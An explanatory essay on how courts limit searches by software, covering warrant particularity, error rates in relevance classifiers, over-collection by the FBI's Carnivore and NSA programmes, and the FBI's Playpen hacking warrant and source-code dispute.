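# Autonomous Police Search Tools and the Limits of a Court Order

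## What a warrant limits, and what it means to let software apply the limits

An autonomous search tool is software that selects, without a person approving each decision, which data to read, copy, send or delete. Police use such tools on seized phones and computers, on devices that suspects are still using, and on network traffic. The simplest tools are filters that match a fixed list of account names, and the newest are artificial intelligence (AI) agents designed to identify messages related to a crime.

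Police generally need a court's permission for searches like these, and the permission has limits. If a detective oversteps them, a defence lawyer can ask her on the witness stand what she opened and why. When software does the search, somebody has to turn the judge's words into settings or instructions beforehand, and somebody has to be able to reconstruct afterwards what the program did with them.

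### What a warrant permits

A search warrant is a court order that permits a search of a named place for named things, on stated grounds. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and requires every warrant to rest on probable cause and to describe particularly the place to search and the things to seize. The framers were responding to general warrants, which had let British officers in the colonies look for smuggled goods more or less wherever they chose.

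Probable cause is the ground for a search, which the Supreme Court defines as a "fair probability" that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. Particularity is the rule that a warrant must describe specifically what police may search and seize. Lawyers often confuse it with the rule against overbreadth. Granick's *Making Warrants Great Again*, a 2026 paper that sets out the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) case for stricter warrants, distinguishes the two. A warrant is overbroad if it authorises a wider search than probable cause supports, and it lacks particularity if its limits are so unclear that the officer gets to choose them. A warrant for "every file on the laptop" is clear, but it is overbroad if police have grounds to look only for one forged invoice. Software can apply a clear limit exactly, whether or not that limit is lawful.

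Responsive data are the data that a warrant allows police to take. Over-collection is reading, copying or keeping data that the warrant does not cover.

In the United States, the plain view rule lets police use evidence of another crime that they come upon during a lawful search. In a house, the size of the thing they are looking for limits where they can look, so officers searching for a rifle may not open a spice box. Size sets no such limit on a hard drive. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Computer Searches*, a guide for police and prosecutors in California, gives the usual version of the rule for files, which lets officers seize data the warrant doesn't list if they had a right to open the file and, on opening it, had probable cause to think it was evidence of a crime. Drug investigators who come across an image of child abuse may therefore keep that file, but they need a second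 warrant before they look for more.

### How a digital search runs

Police first seize the device. A forensic laboratory then makes an exact "mirror" copy of everything on it, usually through hardware that blocks any writing to the original, because connecting a disk in the ordinary way can change its timestamps. Software rebuilds the files from the copy, recovers some of the deleted ones and indexes the text. After that, investigators query the copy by date, keyword, file type or source application. Some programs also offer what Granick calls "fuzzy" searches, which return items based on a calculated probability of a match. An officer can use these to search for pictures of weapons or drugs. At the end, police keep the responsive data and either retain, return or delete the rest.

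So the search begins with a very large over-collection, which courts knowingly accept for practical reasons. The sample affidavit in the Alameda guide lists most of them: the quantity of data is enormous, the evidence may be in hidden or deleted files, encryption and self-destruct programs take time to defeat, and a careless search can alter the evidence. A thorough search on the spot would also keep officers in somebody's home for days or weeks. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 allows this compromise by letting a warrant authorise the seizure or copying of stored data and a later review "consistent with the warrant". The deadline for carrying out the warrant applies to the copying but not the review.

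The compromise is harder to justify for online accounts. A company such as Google or Facebook can preserve an account and hand over only certain categories of data from certain dates, and a suspect can't disguise a photograph as a friend request. Granick argues that police should seldom receive a whole account, though she notes that some judges see no difference between an email account and a hard drive.

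Two later stages, reading the files and handling the leftover data, get less attention than they deserve. The Alameda guide advises that officers often need to read or skim most or all of the files, and should stop once they see that a file lies outside the warrant. By then they have already read part of it. Little is public about what happens to the leftover data. Granick cites a prosecutor's 2020 letter indicating that the FBI had loaded unsorted data from an email warrant into a central database and searched it hundreds of times in ways the warrant had not authorised, sometimes for other investigations.

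### Ten baseball players

The best-known American case of digital over-collection, *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.*, did not involve autonomous software. This account follows the 2010 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In 2002 federal investigators began looking into the Bay Area Lab Cooperative (Balco), which they suspected of supplying steroids to baseball players. That same year the players' union agreed to drug tests for all players, on the assurance that the results would stay anonymous and confidential. The tests were meant only to show whether more than 5% of players were using banned substances. Comprehensive Drug Testing, a company, ran the programme and kept the list of names and results.

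The investigators learned of ten players who had tested positive, and a magistrate judge gave them a warrant for the records of those ten. Because the government had explained at length how data can be hidden or booby-trapped, the judge let agents remove almost any computer equipment they found. In exchange, the warrant required trained computer staff rather than the case agents to do the first sorting, and it gave the government 60 days to return anything the warrant did not cover.

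The agents turned down the company's offer to hand over the ten players' records. Instead, they copied a directory of thousands of files, with test results for hundreds of other baseball players, athletes in thirteen other sports organisations and a business unrelated to sport. A computer specialist at the scene made the copy and gave it to the case agent without sorting it further. The agent opened a spreadsheet and scrolled right to the column that showed everybody's results. The government later admitted that it had taken the directory partly to see whether it held anything beyond what the warrant allowed.

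Prosecutors argued that the other names had been in plain view. The court replied that if police must open every file to be sure what is in it, then everything they choose to seize comes into plain view, which gives them a strong reason to seize more. The judges upheld orders requiring the government to return the data and cancelling its later subpoenas for the same records. This came too late for some players, because newspapers had already printed their names from the list.

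The agent could easily have obeyed. Judge Carlos Bea, who agreed with the result, explained in a footnote that the agent could have selected the ten rows in Excel, pasted them into a blank workbook and scrolled to the right there. A simple script would have done the same in less than a second. The best argument for letting software apply a warrant's limits is that a program, unlike an agent, won't look through the other rows out of curiosity. But the magistrate had already ordered that the people who sorted the data be kept separate from the people who investigated, and that separation failed because the specialist handed over the whole copy. A filter fails in the same way if the investigators control its settings or can get at the unfiltered data.

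### May a judge dictate the method?

In an earlier version of the ruling, issued in 2009, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski's majority opinion set rules for digital warrants in general. Investigators would have to give up reliance on plain view, leave the sorting to walled-off specialists or an outside party, and tell the judge the actual risk that evidence would be destroyed. They would also have to design the search to uncover only data for which they had probable cause, then destroy or return the rest. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Electronic Search Procedures* (2010) records the complaint of Elena Kagan, then the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, that the rules were having a chilling effect on prosecutors who needed new warrants. In the 2010 version, the rules appear only as advice, in a separate opinion that Kozinski and four colleagues signed.

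*Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure* (Kerr, 2010) argues that a judge who issues a warrant has no power to dictate how police search, and that any conditions the judge sets on how they do so have no legal effect. Kerr also thought such conditions unwise, because the judge hears only from the government, before anyone has looked at the device, and will often guess wrong about what is reasonable. He argued that once conditions exist, lawyers dispute whether police complied with them rather than whether the search was reasonable, so the courts never develop general standards. Kerr would instead have judges review the search after it has happened.

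Ohm (2011), in *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges*, replied that Kerr had focused on the wrong part of the Fourth Amendment. Ohm thinks conditions on a search serve probable cause and particularity, which judges have always assessed in advance. If the conditions served only to make the search reasonable, they could perhaps wait until afterwards. No magistrate would sign a warrant for two houses on evidence about one, and Ohm sees a computer warrant without conditions as a warrant for a great many houses. Without conditions, a conscientious judge might have to refuse nearly every computer warrant.

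Much of their disagreement is over four Supreme Court cases, and Ohm has the stronger argument on most of them. In one, a judge went to an adult bookshop and decided on the spot what to seize, which is very different from writing conditions in chambers. In another, about a hidden microphone, the defendant claimed that the warrant had to specify the method of entry. The Court disagreed, but it called advance disclosure the "preferable approach". A third dealt with whether police must knock before they enter. The fourth, *United States v. Grubbs*, is harder for Ohm, because the Court said there that particularity covers only the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Ohm replies that *Grubbs* concerned whether police had to leave a copy of an affidavit, and that the Court has yet to face the special problem of computers. Both points are true, but they leave him hoping that the Court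 would treat computers differently.

Other courts have since taken a modest position. In *In re Application for Search Warrant* (Dooley, 2012), the Vermont Supreme Court reviewed ten conditions that a judge had attached to a computer search in an identity-theft case. The court struck out the one that abolished plain view and kept the other nine. It held that judges may impose such conditions, but was careful not to hold that they must. The federal appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states repeated in 2026 that a warrant has to describe the items sought on a computer but need not set out a search strategy. Ohm's side still has academic support. *The Post-Riley Search Warrant* proposes that judges specify in advance how police may search a phone.

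The dispute has practical consequences for software. When a judge writes a search method into a warrant, it already serves as a partial specification that a programmer can build to and a court can test the software against. Kerr's preferred review after the event instead requires an audit log, a record of what a tool did, when and for whom, that others can check. Granick reports that officers generally do not keep search logs voluntarily. Without a log, a judge who reviews a search afterwards has little to rely on except the word of the people who ran it.

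### What the software decides

It helps to break a tool's work into separate decisions, because a person may supervise one of them closely and another not at all.

| Decision | What the tool settles | What "without human review" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Which devices, accounts or folders to look in | Nobody approves the places before the tool enters them |
| Read | Which items to open and process | The program goes through the content and no officer sees it |
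| Classify | Whether an item is responsive | Nobody checks the labels, or somebody checks only the items labelled responsive |
| Copy | Which items go into the case file | Investigators receive a finished set and cannot tell how the tool chose it |
| Send | What leaves the device or laboratory, and who gets it | The data arrive before anyone can object |
| Delete | What to destroy, and when | Nobody looks at an item before it is gone |

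If an officer reviews the items a search tool flags, the police force can truthfully say that a human makes the final decision, even if nobody has ever checked a sample of what the tool passed over. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A wrong label does little harm if someone catches it in time, but nobody can restore a deleted file that had no other copy.

A warrant's limits can be bright-line or judgment-based. A machine can check a bright-line limit directly, such as a date range or an account name. A judgment-based limit depends on meaning and context, such as whether material is intimate or relevant to a crime. German constitutional law has an especially demanding limit of this kind, which bars the state from exploiting anything in the core area of private life, the most intimate sphere. Many warrants mix the two kinds. The Tenth Circuit's *Armendariz v. City of Colorado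 Springs* (2026) concerned a protester whose bicycle landed in front of a running police officer at a housing march in July 2021. Police obtained a warrant for her phones and computers. One of its two parts covered photographs, messages, emails and location data from 5 June to 7 August 2021 that were "determined to be relevant to this investigation". A program can easily apply the dates, but deciding what is relevant to an alleged assault with a bicycle takes judgment.

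The other part of the warrant was a list of keywords with no time limit, including "bike", "housing", "right" and the first names of several activists. Software could apply this list perfectly and return every message in which the woman had ever told a friend "you're right", and the warrant let police seize all of them. The court held that she had plausibly alleged a Fourth Amendment violation because the list was not tied to the alleged crime, was not limited by the date the police already knew, and did not distinguish between what officers could search and what they could keep. One judge dissented, and the ACLU of Colorado reports that the city and the FBI have asked the full court to rehear the case.

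The keyword list shows the risk of replacing a limit that requires judgment with a bright-line rule that is easier to apply. Compliance with the rule can be checked, but the rule covers different data from the original limit. AI products that review seized phones are meant to avoid this problem by assessing relevance directly, so how well they keep to the original limit depends on how often they misjudge relevance.

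### What an error rate of 1% does to a phone

Suppose a phone holds 200,000 items (messages, photographs, emails and app records), and 400 of them are within the warrant's scope. Three figures describe how well a tool sorts them. Recall is the share of in-scope items that the tool finds. The false positive rate is the share of out-of-scope items that it wrongly selects. Precision is the share of selected items that are in scope.

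A tool with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would find 380 of the 400 responsive items. It would also select 1% of the other 199,600, which is 1,996 items that the warrant does not cover. Of the 2,376 items selected, 380 would be responsive, so precision would be 16%, with about five items wrongly selected for each correct one.

The trouble is the rarity of what police are looking for. If *s* is the share of items on the phone that are responsive, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

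precision = *sR* / (*sR* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

With *s* at 0.2%, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better recall hardly helps. Even a tool that found all 400 responsive items would have a precision under 17%. To reach 90%, the tool could return only about 42 wrong items, which means a false positive rate of roughly 0.02%, nearly fifty times lower than its current rate. On a phone where 20,000 of the 200,000 items are responsive, though, the original tool would have a precision of 91%. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know what share of the items on the test phone were responsive.

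Compared with what the warrant allows, 1,996 stray items is a lot, but it is 99% less private material than an officer would see by skimming everything, as envisaged in the Alameda guide. The effect of the tool's errors also depends on what it does with the items. If it only classifies them, an officer reads the 1,996 stray items and puts them aside. If it copies the items it selects, the stray ones go into the case file. If it deletes everything it did not select, the 20 responsive items it missed are lost too, and one of those might have cleared the suspect.

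Lowering the false positive rate usually requires a stricter threshold, which usually lowers recall, so somebody has to decide how much evidence to give up for how much privacy. The law offers little guidance on that choice, and the Supreme Court has never put a number on "fair probability", its test for probable cause. Granick asks in a footnote whether a match reported with 20% certainty gives police probable cause to open the file. In the example above, an item the tool selects has a 16% chance of being responsive.

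## Interception filters that took too much: Carnivore and the NSA's court-supervised systems

American agencies have run interception filters under court supervision and still collected a great deal of data that no court had approved. These filters apply bright-line limits, such as an email address, a network address or a phone number, which should be the easy kind to apply. The best-documented cases are Carnivore, an FBI system for email and web traffic, and three programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In most of these cases the matching worked, and the problem was in the settings, the data that companies supplied, or what officials had told the judge.

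### How Carnivore chose what to record

Data cross the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of the sending and receiving computers. Carnivore was a program on an ordinary PC that the FBI installed at a suspect's internet provider when the provider could not collect the court-ordered data itself. After the system became public in 2000 and caused alarm, the Justice Department commissioned an outside review from the IIT Research Institute (IITRI). *Independent Technical Review of the Carnivore System* (Smith, Crider and colleagues, 2000) examined the system in some detail.

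A one-way tap sent Carnivore a copy of the traffic on one stretch of the provider's network. Carnivore checked each packet against its filter settings, saved matching packets to a removable disk and discarded the rest. Agents controlled the machine over a phone line and used two other programs to turn the saved packets back into emails and web pages.

The operator could filter by network address, type of traffic, email address or a string of text. If a court order covered one email account, the agent typed in its address. Many providers gave customers a new network address at each login, so Carnivore could also detect the message that assigned one to the suspect and then follow that address. In full mode it recorded whole packets, which required a wiretap order based on probable cause. In pen mode, named after the device that records the numbers dialled from a phone, it kept addressing information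 and replaced the content of messages with Xs. The FBI could get permission for pen mode much more easily. The Xs preserved the length of the content, so an agent could work out how long a subject line was, and the reviewers thought that even recording this length might exceed a court order.

Carnivore recorded nothing with its default settings, but an operator could click a single button to make it record all email, web pages and other traffic of the same kind on the line. Each further filter narrowed the capture, so an operator who forgot one collected more data. Someone who selected email traffic but left the address field empty would get the email of every customer on that part of the network. The program also accepted a range of network addresses that covered the entire internet. FBI procedure required agents to narrow the collection, but the software would run even if they had not.

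Some errors could happen without carelessness. If Carnivore missed the packet that ended a suspect's session, it might go on to record the next customer who received the same address. The reviewers considered this conceivable but expected an agent to notice it when reading the results. The settings screen also had a field for the suspect's current address, but the code ignored it.

The reviewers found that turning a court order into settings was usually straightforward. In one case the FBI asked prosecutors to obtain a new order because the first was ambiguous. That was surely the right response, but it depended on a person noticing the ambiguity.

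### The Denver wiretap

In March 2000, the FBI unit investigating Usama bin Laden was using Carnivore for a wiretap in Denver, a case CBS News reported two years later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had sued for the FBI's records and obtained an internal email about the wiretap dated 5 April 2000. According to passages of the email quoted in EPIC's *FBI's Carnivore System Disrupted Anti-Terror Investigation* (2002), the software "did not work correctly" and collected email from people the order didn't cover as well as from the target. The FBI's technician was "apparently so upset" that he destroyed everything, including the email the bureau was entitled to have.

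An official gave a milder account in 2002. He said the FBI had recovered the email and Carnivore had no flaw. The error occurred, he said, because the internet provider had given agents outdated settings for the computers they were tapping. If he was right, Carnivore followed its settings exactly, so testing it beforehand would not have prevented the error.

A week after the internal email, an FBI lawyer wrote that they were unsure how the bureau could test Carnivore without intercepting other people's messages. The IITRI reviewers later did so by building a small laboratory network, with some computers standing in for the targets and others for "innocent bystanders".

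The lawyer also noted that the FBI had to report such errors to a presidential advisory board and explain them to Congress. According to EPIC, the documents do not indicate whether it did so in this case. In Nextgov's *Privacy group picks at Carnivore claims* (2000), Wayne Madsen of EPIC complained that FBI officials had assured Congress in September 2000, six months after Denver, that anything outside a court order would be "instantly vaporized" (his paraphrase). He contrasted this with an FBI laboratory memo from that June, which he read as showing that Carnivore could capture unfiltered traffic. Even if it could, that would not prove that the FBI had used it that way. But the Denver email does show that the filter had let other people's messages through before the officials testified.

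### Everyone was "administrator"

The IITRI reviewers read Carnivore's source code and ran thirteen laboratory tests. They concluded that, when agents used it in accordance with a full wiretap order, Carnivore gave investigators no more than the order allowed. They thought it could protect privacy better than commercial interception software and recommended that the FBI keep using it for precise collection. They found no hidden functions, and reasoned partly that nobody had much incentive to hide any because the advertised ones were already ample for unauthorised surveillance.

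The reviewers' main criticism was that Carnivore did not make its operators accountable. The remote-access program gave each person a separate name and password, but every operator was logged in to Carnivore itself as "administrator", so individual operators could not be identified. Carnivore also kept no audit trail. A password protected the filter settings, but the programmers had written it into the code, and the reviewers changed it with a simple editing tool. Carnivore did not store the settings with the data they had produced. The FBI might therefore have struggled to tell a defence lawyer who had set the filter, and how, on the day it captured a particular email.

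The bureau instead divided the work. Technically trained agents set the filters and did not receive the messages. Case agents read the messages and deleted the irrelevant ones, and the reviewers knew of no check on how they did this. A similar separation broke down in the baseball case, but the reviewers thought this one would hold as long as a few experts from headquarters handled every installation. They warned that the risk would rise if use of Carnivore spread, because no statute required such central control.

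The reviewers reported that the supervising judge could, and regularly did, verify that the collected traffic was what the order authorised. This check was valuable, but a judge could not tell from the captured email who had changed a setting. Defendants also had a weaker remedy than in phone cases. The wiretap statute let them exclude unlawfully intercepted calls from a trial, but not emails. To exclude emails, they had to argue that the interception violated the Fourth Amendment.

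The reviewers recommended individual logins, a full audit trail and separate versions for pen and full collection. They also wanted each file of captured data to include a record of its filter settings and a cryptographic checksum, a short code that reveals later tampering. They said the software should check that settings were reasonable, and that defence lawyers should be able to get the programs that display the data. EPIC said in 2002 that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI had indicated publicly whether it had adopted the recommendations. Reports to Congress in EPIC's *Carnivore FOIA Documents* show that the FBI used commercial software five times in fiscal year 2002 and eight times in 2003, and did not use Carnivore in either year.

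### Why intelligence cases bear on police searches

The NSA cases concern intelligence, not policing. The agency gathers data on a scale that no search warrant would permit, rarely collects it for a prosecution, and the people whose data it collects seldom find out. Its requests go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. A ruling on what the NSA may collect is therefore weak evidence of what a detective may search.

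The division of roles is similar, though. A judge set limits, software applied them, and the judge relied on the agency's description of what the software did. Declassified rulings show both what the judge believed and what was actually happening, which is rare for police tools. The NSA had its own engineers and lawyers, so a police force that buys a search tool from a vendor would probably find it harder to explain the tool to a judge.

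### The alert list

From May 2006, the court approved orders that gave the NSA daily deliveries of phone records, which show who called whom but not what they said. Nearly all the records concerned people nobody was investigating. As a condition, the NSA could search the records only with a phone number for which it had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism.

The NSA also had an alert list, developed before the first order. Every day a program compared the incoming records with the numbers on the list and notified analysts of any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton, the list held 17,835 numbers on 15 January 2009, of which only 1,935, or 11%, had met the required standard.

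The judges had believed that every number on the list met the standard. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that it had put 3,980 numbers on the list and had checked them all against the standard, except for some domestic numbers that had been in direct contact with an approved one. It gave a similar description in every later report up to December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the description had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA later admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

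Justice Department lawyers learned of the mistake at a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009. They emailed the agency the same day to confirm how the alert list worked, and the government notified the court on 15 January. By then the daily comparisons had gone on for more than two and a half years.

The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the court's limits applied only to "archived" data, while the program checked records as they arrived. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive a record and so, on that reading, could have chosen when to obey the court. The agency allowed further analysis only of approved numbers, so for most of the list the breach was limited to the automated comparison, which the court had also forbidden.

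A software fix did not stop the NSA's unapproved searches. In five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising they were searching the restricted data. The NSA then changed its tool so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to that data. One analyst failed to install the new version and ran five more unapproved numbers. Two others ran 280 after the change was fully in place. A wider review found a second automated tool that had used unapproved numbers from May 2006 until 18 February 2009. Separately, the NSA discovered that a filter meant to prevent over-collection had not worked since the site it served opened the previous July.

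Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital and the court had found it lawful if the NSA followed the rules. But on 2 March 2009 he barred the agency from using the records for intelligence unless the court approved each query. The NSA could skip approval only when there was an imminent threat to life, and the government then had to report the query by 5 pm on the next business day. He also demanded a sworn statement that any technical remedy had been "tested and demonstrated to be successful".

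### Ten domestic messages in a sample of 50,440

The next failure involved the content of messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The court approves the general rules for choosing targets and handling the data collected. In one part of the programme, upstream collection, devices monitored internet links and picked out traffic that contained a selector, such as a target's email address.

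The government had told the court that the devices collected individual messages to, from or about a target, and that technical measures would keep out messages between people in the United States, except in "theoretically possible" cases. On 2 May 2011 it wrote to correct this. The devices took whole "transactions", sets of packets that a computer treats as a unit. A transaction might be one email or a bundle of many, as when a webmail service loads an entire inbox. If one message in a bundle mentioned a target's address, the NSA collected every message in it. It had collected data this way since before the court first approved the programme in 2008.

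The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011), by Judge John Bates, reports that after the court sent questions, NSA staff manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions the devices had collected in six months. They found 5,081 bundles, ten of which contained at least one wholly domestic message. Scaled up to all the transactions, that is about 2,600 such bundles in six months. Because ten is a small number to extrapolate from, the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965, and the court estimated roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

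Bates also worried about transactions containing a single message, which the NSA had not checked for domestic messages. The agency would say only that domestic messages should be no more common among them than among the bundles. So the court applied the rate for bundles, 10 in 5,081 or 0.197%, to the 11.9 million single messages. This gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. The yearly figure accounts for most of the "tens of thousands" in the ruling, but it is an upper estimate that relies on a rate measured only in bundles.

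In the NSA's sample, about one transaction in 5,000 was a bundle that included a domestic message, and an error that rare is easy to miss. Before the NSA took the sample, the government had maintained that the agency had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream collection.

The government called these cases a "failure" of its technical measures and argued that the collection was unintentional. Bates disagreed. He wrote that nothing was malfunctioning and that an agency that knows its devices will take domestic messages takes them intentionally. But he approved the targeting rules. The statute required them to prevent the intentional collection of a message when everyone involved was *known* at that moment to be in the United States. The NSA's devices were too crude to identify such messages, so the agency met the requirement. Bates thought this got around the spirit of the law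 but felt bound by the text.

Bates held that the NSA's rules for handling the data, as applied to bundles, did not meet the statute's requirements, and that the programme's treatment of bundles did not satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The agency had proposed to delete a bundle if an analyst recognised a domestic message in it. If the analyst instead found an unrelated message between an American and somebody abroad, the agency would restrict the use of that message but keep the bundle in its database without a label to warn the next reader.

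### A wrong number and 685 million records

In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could use a court order to obtain those up to two "hops" from a target. The first hop covers the numbers in contact with the target, and the second covers the numbers in contact with those.

That was what the court had authorised and what the NSA had built its system to collect. But one phone company sent records with wrong numbers in the field for the person receiving the call. The NSA's software screened incoming records for data that the agency might not be allowed to have, but it did not stop these because the wrong numbers looked much like the ones it normally accepted, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The software then requested the second-hop records of people who had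 never been in contact with the target. In FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019), an intelligence official said that an error in the first hop turned every additional second-hop record into over-collection.

In June 2018 the NSA said that its own analysts had noticed irregularities "several months ago" (NSA, 2018), while PCLOB dates the first of a series of such problems to 2016. Because the agency could not separate the lawful records from the others, it began on 23 May 2018 to delete everything it had received under the programme since 2015. Firstpost reported the deletion in *NSA is deleting more than 685 million call records obtained since 2015*. The NSA told the Justice Department, which told the court.

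The agency also announced that it had dealt with the root cause. But in 2019 it deleted the programme's records again, and it eventually suspended the programme. PCLOB found no intentional abuse and credited NSA staff with working diligently to diagnose and report the problems.

Approving a tool in advance, as the Netherlands does with police hacking software, might well miss an error like this, because the bad data came from outside the tool. The remedy was also indiscriminate, since the NSA, like the upset technician in Denver, destroyed data it was entitled to have along with data it was not.

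### Relying on the agency to report itself

All three disclosures to the court came from the government. Walton acknowledged that the court had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor a programme of this size, and officials reported breaches that no outsider could have found. But self-reporting works only if somebody in the agency understands the system and looks for errors. In 2006 nobody who reviewed the description of the alert list understood it well enough to correct it. Before 2011 the NSA could truthfully report that it had found no domestic messages, because nobody had examined a random sample. Bates complained that the upstream disclosure was the third in less than three years to reveal a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

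The judges had leverage because both programmes needed their renewed approval. Walton could cut off access to the phone records, and Bates could keep asking questions until he had figures. But upstream collection continued by law during the five months between the government's letter and Bates's ruling.

A judge who signs an ordinary search warrant has less power than that. Police need an extension to continue a wiretap beyond thirty days, and the IITRI reviewers noted that the judge keeps jurisdiction over the order. After police search a seized phone, they have no order to renew. If the software took too much, the judge will probably hear of it only if prosecutors bring charges and a defence lawyer thinks to ask.

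## The FBI's remote searches: a fixed list of data on thousands of computers

In February 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing images of child abuse, and ran it for about two weeks to identify its users. The FBI's software searched more than 8,000 computers around the world under a single warrant signed by one judge. It was supposed to take only the same seven pieces of information from each computer. The bureau has since used similar warrants to delete malicious software from the computers of people it does not suspect of anything.

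### Seven pieces of information

Playpen ran on Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that a website can't see where its visitors are. The site had more than 200,000 registered accounts. Once the FBI controlled the server, it could watch what each account did but couldn't tell who was using it. The appeals court explained in *United States v. Taylor* that tracing a visitor in the usual way would have led only to the "exit node", the last relay in the chain.

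So the FBI had the site send visitors code that exploited a flaw in their browsers and made their computers send information to the FBI. The bureau called this code a network investigative technique. Welty calls it "malware" in *Search Warrants Authorizing Law Enforcement Computer Hacking and Malware*.

The warrant listed the data the code could take, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendant's Motions to Suppress Evidence* (2016) reproduces the list. The main item was the computer's real IP address, the number that routes internet traffic to it, with the date and time. The others were the operating system type, the computer's name, the active user account's name, the MAC address (a number that identifies network hardware), an identifier the code generated to tell one computer's data from another's, and whether the code had already reached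 that computer.

Because the list was fixed, the software had almost nothing to decide. It never had to classify a message or photograph as relevant, so the error rates that matter so much in sorting a phone's contents do not arise. A technician can also test the design easily by running the code on a laboratory computer, recording what it sends and comparing that with the list.

The FBI also could not do much with the data alone. It linked one IP address to an account called "Pewter", which had spent 99 hours on the site, and traced the address to the home of Jay Michaud in Vancouver, Washington. A second judge then issued an ordinary warrant for the home, and agents seized his computers.

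The warrant covered anyone who logged in, but an agent testified that in Michaud's case the FBI sent the code only when the user opened a forum whose title advertised abuse videos. This narrower trigger tied the search more closely to a crime, but the FBI chose it voluntarily and the warrant did not require it.

### Where the computers were, and how many

At the time, Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, generally let a magistrate judge authorise searches only in her own district. The judge who signed the Playpen warrant sat in eastern Virginia, where the FBI had put the server, but Michaud's computer was on the other side of the country.

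Judge Robert Bryan, who heard Michaud's case, decided that the warrant authorised searches outside Virginia, because it defined the computers by their users' logins and the application said "wherever located". But he held that it "technically" broke the letter of Rule 41, though not its spirit. The rule had an exception for tracking devices that police install in one district and that later move to another. Bryan declined to extend this exception to a computer that had never been in Virginia. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also found a violation in *United States v. Werdene* (2018), according to Justia's summary.

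This software could not have been kept within even a limit as clear as a district boundary, because the FBI didn't know where a computer was until the code had sent back its IP address, and by then the search was over. National borders posed the same problem. Motherboard reported from a hearing transcript that the FBI had obtained over 8,000 IP addresses and hacked computers in 120 countries. Colin Fieman, a public defender, put the total at about 8,700 computers, with at least 1,152 investigations and about 214 arrests, according to Silicon UK. Some of the computers were in Russia, China and Iran. IBTimes UK's *Playpen* describes a worry that those countries might now feel free to hack Americans in their own criminal investigations.

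Michaud also argued that a warrant for so many people was a general warrant. Bryan disagreed, because the warrant described exactly which computers the FBI could search and people were unlikely to find a Tor site like this one by accident. Kerr, who opposes judges' conditions on how police search, has suggested that there may still be a limit on how many people one warrant can cover. Welty is more concerned about sites that mix lawful and unlawful material, where logging in is weak evidence of a crime.

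Bryan's answer seems right for Playpen. The government needs probable cause for each user, and other people's guilt or innocence doesn't change whether it had probable cause in his case. The number of computers matters more for mistakes, since a fault in the code would recur on every computer it reached.

Some trial judges thought that no warrant was needed, because internet providers and websites see IP addresses all the time. Bryan compared Michaud's address to an unlisted telephone number. But *Government Hacking* (2018), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that breaking into a computer is inherently a search, and the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the Playpen code required a warrant. If the Fourth Amendment did not apply, the FBI would not have needed a judge to approve a fixed list of data to collect.

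### The fight over the source code

Michaud's lawyers asked for all of the software's code so that Vlad Tsyrklevich, a malware expert, could check whether it did anything beyond what the warrant allowed, Vice reported. An "exploit" broke into the computer, a "payload" collected the data, another program generated the identifiers, and software on the government's side recorded what came back.

The court's *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (2016) gives the history of the dispute. In December 2015 the government told the defence that it would hand over the code, but it then changed its mind, even though Michaud would have accepted a review by an expert with a security clearance at a secure government site. In February 2016 Bryan ordered disclosure. The government said it had caught Michaud by hacking, and Bryan thought it was fair for Michaud to ask "how do you do it?"

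The government asked Bryan to reconsider and showed him evidence at a private hearing in May. He concluded that Michaud had a right to see the code, but that the government also had a right to keep it secret. Later that month he excluded all the evidence obtained through the tool but refused to dismiss the case, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors appealed, but in March 2017 they dropped the charges rather than disclose the code.

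The government had a serious reason for secrecy. Disclosing such a tool's code can make it useless and endanger other operations that rely on it (Garcha, 2018). Prosecutors also argued that the defence could check what mattered without the exploit. In three related cases before Bryan, they offered the payload, the code for the identifiers and a recording of the network traffic between each defendant's computer and the FBI. The court's *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing* (2016) shows that the defence had not yet examined the recordings and believed part of the payload was missing.

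A recording of the traffic is good evidence of what the computer sent to the FBI, so it can help show whether the tool took an eighth item, but it can't show what the exploit did to the computer. The government's expert, Brian Levine, testified that he had not reviewed the exploit or the server software either.

That gap decided part of one of the three cases, in which David Tippens argued that the exploit might have left his computer open to someone else, who could have planted the images. Both sides signed a statement that an exploit could possibly change security settings in a way that let someone run commands without the owner's knowledge. At first Bryan let the government withhold the code, partly because the government said the parts already disclosed were enough to test Tippens's theory.

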